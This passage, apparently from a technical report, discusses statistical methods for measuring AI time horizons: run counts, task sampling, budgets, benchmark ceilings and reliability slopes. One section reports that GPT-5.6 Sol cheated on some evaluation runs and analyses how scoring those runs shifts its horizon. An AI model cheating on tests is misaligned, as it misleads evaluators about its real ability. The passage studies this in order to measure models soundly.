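The repetition limit may be higher for long tasks than for programming exercises, because an early difference can affect everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, even at a temperature of zero. In one example, two runs wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and then phrased the next step differently. One then searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense-claim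 task on which a model earned 19 of 28 points in one run and none in another. This single example doesn't show how common such differences are, and a different model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for agents, since multiplying the variance between single-run scores by the number of tasks, 500, gives W. The repetition limit is about 2.0 for DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34% of the issues, and 1.35 for Devstral-2, which solved 64%. Ten runs are too few to estimate these variances well, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs for each pairing it tested, all on one task. This shows the whole distribution of outcomes for that task, but B cannot be estimated when P is one.

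METR's data suggest a limit nearer the lower end. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. It always succeeded on half of the rest and always failed on the other half. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on every mixed task, W would be only half of B and the limit would be 1.5.

At the long end of the range, this makes the number of tasks the main constraint. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 in TH1 to 31 in TH1.1. For a model that passes half of these tasks, with one run each, the increase cuts the standard error of its score on them from 13.4 percentage points to 9.0. With a repetition limit of 1.5, unlimited runs on the 31 tasks would reduce the error to 7.3, while a single run on each of 62 tasks would reduce it to 6.4. These figures assume the tasks are unrelated, so the real errors are somewhat larger.

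Adding long tasks to a benchmark takes a lot of human time, because people have to do them first. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, not counting failed attempts or the work of designing the tasks. That is more than Kwa and colleagues spent on timing people for all of TH1. Even two attempts per task leave considerable uncertainty about its length. If 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, 80% of two-attempt averages would fall within a factor of about 2.2. The same 3,200 hours would cover 100 tasks with one attempt each. For a 50% horizon this is probably a better use of the time, because it halves the task-sampling variance and still averages the errors in human times over the same number of attempts. However, a failed attempt would leave a task without a time, and noisier times flatten the success curve, which matters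 more for the 80% horizon.

Halving the standard error of an estimated level takes four times as many independent tasks. Narrowing METR's usual uncertainty from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of 1.4 would take roughly 320 task families of the present kind instead of 80. A forecaster who would make the same decision whether the horizon was four hours or eight should not wait for a test that large.

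### What 99% reliability would require

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion time. A standard calculation gives the same number. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tasks, so passing them all is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If a model failed three of the 300, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so even a test of this size gives only a rough estimate.

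Repeated runs cannot replace those tasks. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks also give 300 results, but all 300 can pass if the model is weak at a type of task missing from the 30. METR therefore asks for tasks that are diverse, and realistic enough to include whatever would make the model fail in actual use.

Scoring has to be more accurate than the level of reliability it measures. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect model scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR therefore wants errors in far fewer than 1% of tasks. For comparison, METR removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks, or 9%, when it prepared TH1.1. An error rate of about that size has a limited effect on a 50% horizon but would make a 99% horizon meaningless.

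The tasks would also have to be very short, since current models reach 99% only on short tasks, and METR expects these to be harder to design and to time reliably. If each range covered one doubling of human time, three adjacent ranges would need about 900 tasks, four times the total in TH1.1. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do. This is weak evidence, since METR calculates both of those horizons from the same two-parameter curve. A forecast about work that needs 99% reliability therefore assumes a curve shape that nobody has tested with METR's tasks.

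### Choosing tests by signal and noise

A tester can also improve a result by choosing better tests. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to choose between benchmarks for developers who train small models to decide how to train a large one. They measure signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the mean score. They measure noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the mean. Those last few checkpoints should be almost equally capable.

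To test the idea, they used models trained on 25 different datasets, in several sizes up to a billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether a benchmark ranked the small models in the same order as the large ones. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often this happened (R² = 0.626). Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. A benchmark is useful only if different models get different scores on it and those scores don't jump around too much from one checkpoint to the next.

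They also found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios ranked models more reliably than the full exam did, which appears to contradict the advice to add tasks. Adding tasks helps only if the new ones are sound, because the variance formula assumes that each is another draw from the same population. Some of MMLU's subjects add errors instead. Of the 20 subjects with mistakes in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

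Heineman and colleagues also raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by replacing right-or-wrong scores with a measure of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Finer scoring could help horizon estimates too, since a 30-hour attempt scored only as a pass or a fail gives very little information for the time it takes.

Later work has used the method more than it has tested it. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute as Heineman, used the ratio to choose benchmarks while developing a language model. The developers switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full test sets where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applied a signal-to-noise ratio to Portuguese benchmarks, but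 defined it as the mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. By that definition, a benchmark on which every model scores a steady 60% gets a high ratio even though it doesn't distinguish between the models, so the results are not evidence about Heineman and colleagues' ratio. Neither paper was designed to check whether a high ratio leads to better decisions.

The ratio also omits task-sampling noise because, as Wang points out, the successive checkpoints whose variation it uses all answer the same questions. A benchmark with very few questions could therefore have a high ratio and still rank models wrongly on new questions. For horizons, tasks chosen because they separate models well may also no longer represent the work a forecaster cares about. The ratio is therefore suitable for choosing a test to rank models or detect a change of pace, but not one to measure a level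 of capability.

### When to stop testing

A tester can decide how far to go with the following steps:

1. Write down the claim, the tasks it is meant to cover, and the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged.
2. Run each model two or three times on every task, and estimate B and W. For a ranking, estimate them from the differences between the models on each task.
3. Calculate the standard error, counting families of related tasks as the independent units. If the resulting interval is narrow enough for the decision, stop.
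4. If it is too wide, calculate what the standard error would be with unlimited runs, which is √(B/P). If that would be small enough, add runs. If it would still be too large, add tasks, and use the cost formula to choose the number of runs for each.
5. If the necessary tasks are unaffordable, make a weaker claim, such as a wider range for the horizon or a ranking without a level.
6. Stop adding tasks or runs once other errors are larger than the sampling error. When errors in human times may be inflating a horizon by 30%, checking those times is a better use of money than narrowing the interval from 20% to 10%.

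The tester should set these rules before seeing which model is ahead. Someone who keeps adding runs until their preferred model leads will eventually get that result by chance.

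## How long each run must last, and what to report when the test is too easy

The calculations above assume that every run lasts long enough to show whether the model can do the task. But testers limit the time, money or tokens a run may use, and score a run that reaches the limit as a failure. Some of these runs would have passed with a higher limit, so the result understates the model's ability. A test that is too easy can also understate it, because a model that passes nearly every task might have passed harder ones too. In both cases, the measured figure is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

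### What a run limit does to a horizon

Longer tasks usually take an AI model more steps, so a limit on run length cuts off more runs on long tasks than on short ones. With no limit, a model with a slope of 0.6 and a true 50% horizon of 128 minutes would pass about 65% of the time on 64-minute tasks, 50% on 128-minute tasks and 35% on 256-minute tasks. If the limit cuts off none of the runs that would have passed at 64 minutes, a quarter at 128 minutes and half at 256 minutes, the measured success rates become 65%, 38% and 18%. The measured success curve then crosses 50% at about 93 minutes and is steeper than the true one.

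A limit that stays the same from year to year also makes growth look slower than it is. It lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models could otherwise finish more of the long tasks that the limit cuts short.

METR gives each run a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. Its limits seem to have been looser at first. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the models in METR's 2025 study had no time limit and a generous token limit, and failed only by submitting wrong answers. The human contractors had to stop after eight hours. That limit can also shorten horizons, because slower people's attempts at long tasks count as failures and are left out of the recorded times. If a task takes everyone longer than eight hours, it has no timed success, so its length has to be estimated.

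### Raising the limit until success stops rising

The quickest check is to count the runs that the limit ended. Six runs on each of TH1.1's 228 tasks make 1,368 runs. Suppose a model passes 900 of them, fails 400 by giving up or submitting a wrong answer, and is still working at the limit on the other 68. If a higher limit would not have changed the finished runs, the model's success rate without a limit is between 66%, if none of the 68 would have passed, and 71%, if all of them would have.

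A tester should make this count separately for each range of human time. All 68 unfinished runs could be on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which account for only 186 runs. The limit would then have ended 37% of the runs on the tasks that determine a strong model's horizon.

If the range is too wide, the tester can continue the unfinished runs to twice the limit, then to four times, and plot the success rate against the limit. The finished runs don't need repeating, so this often costs less than it seems. If finished runs use half the limit on average and 10% of runs reach it, doubling the limit adds at most 18% to the total cost. If nearly every run reaches the limit, doubling it nearly doubles the total cost. Under the cost formula for repeated runs, the best number of runs per task halves when the cost of a run quadruples.

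The tester can stop once another doubling of the limit raises the success rate by too little to matter for the decision. For example, if none of the 68 continued runs passes, their chance of passing within the extra budget is probably below about 4%, assuming the runs are independent. That bound doesn't apply to a budget a hundred times as large. On some tests, each doubling adds about the same number of successes, and the curve doesn't level off at any limit the tester can run. The tester should then report the success rate and the share of unfinished runs at each limit, and not call any one of those rates the model's ability.

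Continuing a run in this way assumes that the model did not pace itself to fit the original limit. If the tester told the model its limit, the model may have chosen a quicker method than it would have under a higher limit. The tester then needs new runs at each limit to measure the limit's effect.

The right limit also depends on the forecast. Predicting when AI will be cheaper than an employee requires results at a cost below the employee's wages, while predicting when a well-funded group could misuse a model requires results at the most that group could spend.

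### Two tests with large budgets

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, from September 2026, shows how much a result can depend on spending. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

At $300 per problem, the first result cost at most $20,400. The second therefore cost more than ten times as much, or about 3.4 doublings, and added three problems. That is a little under one extra problem per doubling, and these two figures don't show where the increase would stop. A forecaster who saw only one of the scores would either underestimate what the model can do at a high price, from "2 of 68", or overestimate what it does at an ordinary price, from "5 of 68".

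The second figure may also measure something different from the first. An evaluator can spend ten times as much on one long run or on ten short ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in a single run, ten independent runs give it a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once. That is useful if someone can reliably pick out the correct answer, but the success rate of a single run is still 10%. A task horizon is defined by that single-run rate, so pooled results do not belong on the same curve.

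In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, long runs overstated some models' abilities. The speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR had six AI models continue from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

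METR compared the models with people using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget below which an AI achieves more improvement than a human and above which it achieves less. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate, which METR considers very uncertain, came from interviews with two of the most active contributors and from an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

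GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR checked and found that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated price of human work, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%.

Noise can look like progress in a test of this kind. With training time under two minutes, a 1% gain is about a second. Suppose timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and an agent tries 20 changes, none of which helps. The fastest of the 20 will appear about 0.9% faster than the original. With 100 useless changes, the apparent gain rises to about 1.25%. A larger budget lets an agent try more changes, so its apparent score can keep rising with the budget even when it has achieved nothing. The remedy is to time the chosen version and the original again, several times each, and to ignore the timings the agent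 used to make its choice.

The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At $2,500 per percentage point, $3,300 is worth a gain of about 1.3%. If that was Opus 4.8's horizon, as its larger final gain suggests, the model made most of its 1.5% gain in the first third of its budget. Raising the limit well beyond $10,000 would then probably have added little, whereas extra spending on the Erdős problems still produced solutions.

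### Why a ceiling gives only a lower bound

A generous run limit does not help when the tasks are too easy. METR first had this problem with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The interval for the model's horizon extended beyond 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January, METR reported that adding 17 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 lowered the upper end to about 12 hours.

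The improvement lasted about a month. On 20 February METR put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected the regularisation mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it depends on the assumed shape of the success curve, not on observed failures at that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

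Five tasks can hardly set an upper limit on a model's horizon. Suppose each task takes a human 20 hours, the model attempts each one once, and its slope is 0.6. The chance of passing exactly four of the five is 31% if its true horizon is 40 hours and 29% if it is 320 hours, so that result barely distinguishes between horizons that differ by a factor of eight. The result is about half as likely if the horizon is 20 hours, so it gives some evidence against low values.

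Shorter tasks narrow the range of possible horizons only if the forecaster knows the slope. A model that passes 88% of four-hour tasks could have a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, or a 320-hour horizon and a slope of about 0.32. The two curves diverge at lengths where the test has few tasks or none.

"At least 16 hours" is not a strict minimum either, since the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. Errors in the recorded human times could lower the figure further. METR's rough 30% correction for them would reduce a 16-hour bound to about 11 hours. The exact lengths of the longest tasks seem to matter less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours reduced 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

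Press accounts can blur the difference between a horizon and success on a single task. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Completing one such task is a much weaker result than passing half of all tasks that long.

### Using a lower bound in a trend

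A forecaster fitting a trend could record Mythos Preview's horizon as 16 hours, leave the model out, or treat 16 hours as a lower bound. Recording it as 16 hours penalises a trend that predicts 64 hours as much as one that predicts 4, although the test provides far more evidence against 4. Leaving the model out removes it because it did well. If two models come out in the same month, one with a measured horizon of 10 hours and the other above the ceiling, dropping the second makes that month's best model look weaker than it was.

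Statisticians call a value known only to exceed some bound a censored observation, and there is a standard way to fit one. A measured horizon contributes the normal probability density at its distance from the trend. A lower bound contributes the probability that the horizon exceeds the bound:

1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)

Here c is the base-2 logarithm of the bound, μ is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon the trend predicts for the model's release date, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation σ, in doublings, covers both the scatter of models around the trend and the error in measuring them. The lower half of Mythos Preview's interval, from 16 hours down to 8.5, implies a measurement error of nearly half a doubling. The table uses σ = 0.5 to show how well each prediction fits under the two treatments. A perfect match scores 1 in the middle column.

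| Horizon the trend predicts | Fit if 16 hours is a measurement | Fit if 16 hours is a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 8 hours | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32 hours | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 64 hours | 0.0003 | Almost 1 |

A lower bound can therefore raise the estimated trend but never lower it. It rules out very slow growth but not fast growth. If all the newest models are at the ceiling, the data put no upper limit on recent growth, and adding another model reported as "at least 16 hours" does not change that. Any upper limit in the forecast then comes from the older models and the assumption that the trend has not changed.

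The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below the 16-hour mark, so it can be included as a measurement, but with an asymmetric error, because its interval extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it on a logarithmic scale. A symmetric error would understate the chance that the horizon is much longer than 12 hours. It is better to fit the trend directly to all the models' pass-or-fail results, so that the trend includes the uncertainty about long horizons. This still requires an assumption about how the success rate falls with human time beyond 30 hours.

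### Other ways to get a number

One way around the ceiling is to raise the required success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called the concern that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph a red herring, because the model had reached the test's ceiling only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. At 80%, its horizon was about four hours, well within the range of task lengths. His point is fair for forecasts about work that needs 80% reliability. However, the 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve, and METR has too few tasks to measure a horizon at much higher rates. The test also still gives only a lower bound on the 50% horizon.

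Another option is to infer the horizon from an index such as the ECI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate avoids METR's ceiling by assuming that the relationship continues above it. A small error in the relationship affects the estimate more as the extrapolation goes further. For a model ten points above the last reliable measurement, five points per doubling gives a fourfold longer horizon, four points gives a factor of 5.7, and six gives 3.2. Naam distrusts these estimates because AI models complete much shorter tasks in companies' own research.

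*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to estimate how long a task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual S-shaped curve no longer fitted well. The paper therefore added ten invented benchmarks with human times between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them.

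The invented failures force the curve down and produce a finite horizon, but the upper limit comes from the assumption that the model would fail those tasks, not from its observed behaviour. If the model could do a fifth of the two-hour tasks, the estimate would be too low. The analysis states this assumption and includes a sensitivity test, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on it. METR's logistic curve also relies on an assumption about lengths with no tasks, but that assumption is less visible because the horizon looks the same on a chart whether or not there are tasks near it.

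### When the score itself is in dispute

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks like another ceiling but has a different cause. The estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest.

Counting a cheating run as a failure gives a lower horizon than counting it as a success, and leaving the run out generally gives a figure in between. None of these choices recovers what the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting every cheating run as a failure is too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out could inflate the estimate, because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, which would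 make the remaining set too easy.

The shortage of long tasks makes the problem worse, because the runs a model fails on them are almost the only evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. If a scoring rule counts some of those failures as passes, the fitted curve flattens and can cross 50% at a task length far beyond the data. The figure of more than 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

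The three figures come from different rules for scoring a run, so a trend fit should not treat them as noisy measurements of the same quantity. Their geometric mean, about 60 hours, does not correspond to any of the rules. The forecaster should choose the rule that matches the question, use it for every model, and repeat the fit with the other rules to see whether the forecast changes. For a forecast of useful work, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because an employer would not accept the result. Under that rule, 11.3 hours can serve as a cautious estimate of what the model could do without cheating, provided METR caught nearly all of the cheating, since any it missed would still count as success and raise the horizon.

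### METR's longer tasks

METR published TH2 on 20 November 2026, in an update on capabilities of public models that could help speed up AI research and development. Kinniment and colleagues note in the report's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". TH2 has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement and have no score that a program can check.

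Newsroom America reported that METR had found some capabilities still improving exponentially, although models were weaker at judgement than at coding. The models covered included Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Raising the ceiling makes human times harder to obtain. METR already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and timing someone on a task of several weeks costs far more. Kinniment and colleagues discuss estimating difficulty and timing humans together in an appendix. When a set relies on expert estimates, a forecaster can roughly calculate how much accuracy is lost. If 20 long tasks near a model's horizon had independent errors of the size METR found in such estimates, their average length would typically be off by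 a factor of about 1.3. Averaging would not remove a shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

To raise the ceiling, longer tasks must also be harder for AI models. Difficulty could level off between 30 and 100 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a model that passed the 30-hour tasks would then pass most of the 100-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. The most useful plot here shows success rates against human time, with enough tasks on both sides of the horizon to show whether success falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on similar diagnostics.

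A horizon measured on TH2 can't be directly substituted for a lower bound from TH1.1. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1, even though those sets share most of their tasks, and a larger change in the tasks could shift a horizon further. To chart old and new results together, a forecaster therefore needs some models that METR has tested on both TH1.1 and TH2, particularly when estimating the doubling time.

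A token limit high enough for a 16-hour task may be too low for one that takes a person several weeks. If a model runs out of tokens on the new tasks, its failures show only that the runs ended too early, but they can be mistaken for evidence of the upper limit that TH1.1 lacked. Before relying on such an upper limit, a tester should check how many of the failed runs were unfinished and continue some of them.

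## Whether noise and reliability stay stable as models improve

A forecaster who extrapolates a horizon also needs to project the width of the measurement interval and the slope of the success curve. The width determines how precisely anyone will know the horizons of next year's models, and the slope determines how far the 80% or 99% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. A change in one does not imply a change in the other, because a test can measure an unreliable model precisely.

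### How wide the intervals have been

Each ratio in this table is calculated from METR's 95% interval by dividing the upper limit by the lower limit, so that widths can be compared between horizons of minutes and horizons of hours. The third column gives the number of doublings between each horizon and 30 hours, the length of the longest task.

| Model | 50% horizon | Doublings left to 30 hours | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
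|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 0.9 or less | 6.5 |

The first five ratios come from the intervals METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026, before it corrected its regularisation mistake in March. The last two use corrected intervals, which are 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (from Cotra's account) and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview (from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). The correction does not explain the jump at Opus 4.6, because that model's original interval of 6 to 98 hours gives an even higher ratio of 16.

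The width does not change steadily with release date. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 have the same ratio, even though they came out more than two and a half years apart. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its ratio is three times as large.

METR also measured Opus 4.5 on two task sets, which comes close to an experiment. The ratio was roughly 10 on TH1 and 4.3 on TH1.1. The longest tasks took about 30 hours in both sets, but TH1.1 had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but the interval most likely narrowed because TH1.1 had more tasks above the model's horizon, and adding a single very long task would not have narrowed it much.

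Mythos Preview was closer to the ceiling than Opus 4.6 but had a narrower interval, so distance from the ceiling alone does not determine an interval's width. This may be partly because Opus 4.6 had an unusually flat fitted curve. An error in a model's log-odds of success is divided by the curve's slope to get the error in its horizon, so an error of 0.4 shifts the horizon by one doubling if the slope is 0.4, but by only a little over half a doubling if the slope is 0.7. Two models are too few to show how quickly intervals widen near a ceiling.

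Nearly all the widening was on the upper side. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate, and the upper limit is a factor of 5.5 above it. For Mythos Preview, the factors are 1.9 and 3.4. A test near its ceiling still limits how weak a model could be about as tightly as before.

### What to assume about the next test

If the width depends on the number of tasks above the horizon, it should fall when METR adds long tasks and rise again as models catch up with them. A forecaster should not extrapolate the last few ratios upwards. For a new test, it is reasonable to assume a factor of about two on either side of the estimate, or a standard deviation of about half a doubling. For a test near its ceiling, a factor of about two below the estimate and three to six above it would match the two cases so far.

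TH2 is the current example of such a renewal. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is longer than every task in TH1.1. TH2 would need many tasks of 80 hours, 160 hours and longer to put an upper limit on that horizon as firmly as TH1.1 did for Opus 4.5.

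The table also allows a rough guess at how long a new task set will give usable upper limits. TH1.1 gave a narrow interval with 2.6 doublings of room above the model, but not with 1.3. If the interval stops being narrow at about two, a set with four doublings of room above the best model will stay usable for two more doublings, or about seven months at the reported pace.

The interval on TH2 could be narrow without the horizon being better known, because the bootstrap treats human times as exact and longer tasks depend more on estimated times. In its March note, METR gave the error in an expert's estimate a standard deviation of 1.05 on the natural-logarithm scale. For timed tasks, it used 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of successful attempts. A task with four successful attempts therefore has a standard deviation of 0.39, well under half that of an estimated task. Replacing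 timed tasks with estimated ones can narrow the published interval while increasing total uncertainty.

### Converting one success rate into another

With the slope b defined per doubling of human time, the horizon at a success rate p is:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × 2^(−log(p/(1−p))/b)

The exponent is the number of doublings by which tasks have to shrink before the model reaches the required rate. For 80%, the log-odds are 1.39, and for 99% they are 4.60. METR's own formula uses a slope per unit of the natural logarithm of time, which has to be multiplied by 0.69 to give b. For a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, the results are:

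| Required success rate | Horizon if b = 0.6 | Horizon if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 9.5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 2 minutes 14 seconds |

The model with the steeper curve is more reliable. The horizons implied by the two slopes differ by a factor of 1.5 at 80% reliability and nearly four at 99%, so uncertainty about the slope matters much more for work that requires high reliability. If a company needs 99% success on one-hour tasks, it has to wait for a 50% horizon of about 200 hours with a slope of 0.6, or about 54 hours with a slope of 0.8. If the 50% horizon starts at two hours and doubles every four months, the wait is 27 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

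The 99% figures also depend on the assumption that failures disappear as tasks get shorter. AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so one of METR's alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. Research on human reliability suggested this figure, since people fail trivial tasks perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, the adjustment barely changes the 80% horizon but cuts the 99% horizon from 36 seconds to 16. If models failed 1% of even the easiest tasks, no task would be short enough for a 99% success rate.

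### Whether the slope has changed

For any pair of published horizons, the slope is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between them. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 and o3 at both levels.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
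| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 | 0.41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 | At most 0.69 |

In the table's rows down to Opus 4.6, reliability appears to fall steadily relative to the 50% horizon. This is partly because the method changed. The first three rows use TH1 and the old regularisation, and the last two use TH1.1 without it. The outlying ratio for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on a few failures on very short tasks. When METR changed those failures to passes as a test, the ratio was only about 4.5.

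Errors in human times account for more of it. METR estimated what Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons would be without those errors. For the three curves whose slope could vary, the implied ratios are between 5.0 and 6.0 on all the tasks, and between 4.4 and 5.2 on the private tasks alone. These are close to the unadjusted ratios for o3 and GPT-5. The comparison is not quite fair, because the same adjustment would also raise the older models' 80% horizons and lower their ratios somewhat. Even so, there is little sign that Opus 4.6 was half as reliable as its predecessors relative to its 50% horizon.

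Predictions of held-out results also favour a stable slope, since METR's curve with one slope for all models did better than separate slopes. METR penalised each model's slope for differing from the average, and predictions kept improving as the penalty increased, so it adopted a single slope. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, 11 of their 12 measures favoured the shared slope. The exception was the score for 50% horizons with every task weighted equally. The 50% and 80% horizons METR reports for Opus 4.6 under the shared slope differ by a factor of 5.2, so the shared slope is about 0.58.

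Better predictions show that the measured differences between slopes are mostly noise, not that the true slopes are equal. Neither comparison included a slope that changes with the release date, so a gradual drift could have gone unnoticed. Data from actual work don't settle whether the slope is stable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two ranges are one doubling apart, so the difference in log-odds between them is the slope per doubling of task length. It fell from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October. The slope may really have flattened, or researchers may have begun to give agents different long tasks. An error of five or six percentage points in one of the October figures would also be enough to produce the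 drop.

A modest change in slope would have little effect on forecasts of the 80% horizon. If the slope fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would rise from 5 to 6.8. The 80% horizon would then reach any given length about half a doubling later, which is about two months if horizons double every four months. The delay for a 99% horizon would be about six months. The slope of the newest model alone is a poor guide, so a forecaster can use a slope of about 0.6 with a range from 0.5 to 0.7. That range puts the 80% horizon between a quarter and a seventh of the 50% horizon.

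### Are 80% horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons overstate what models can do by about a factor of ten. He notes that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "80% success at one-hour tasks" is ambiguous. It can refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty, which he calls the typical horizon, or to one picked at random, the marginal horizon.

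A small example shows why the two definitions differ. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for some length. A third of the tasks of that length are easier by 2 in log-odds, which raises its success rate on them by 17 points to 97%. Another third are harder by the same amount, which lowers it by 45 points to 35%. The model's success rate on a random task of that length is therefore 71%, and the tasks would have to be less than half as long for it to reach 80%. At a 50% success rate, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

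In Moss's fit, the variation between tasks is much larger than in this example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he got a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds, compared with METR's 15 minutes. For the best model in his data, the marginal horizon was about six minutes. He thought this rather short but was willing to believe it, because getting the details of a request exactly right on the first attempt is hard. In his forecasts, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the date when models reach a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months if growth is exponential, and by 11 to 14 months under the two accelerating trends he fitted.

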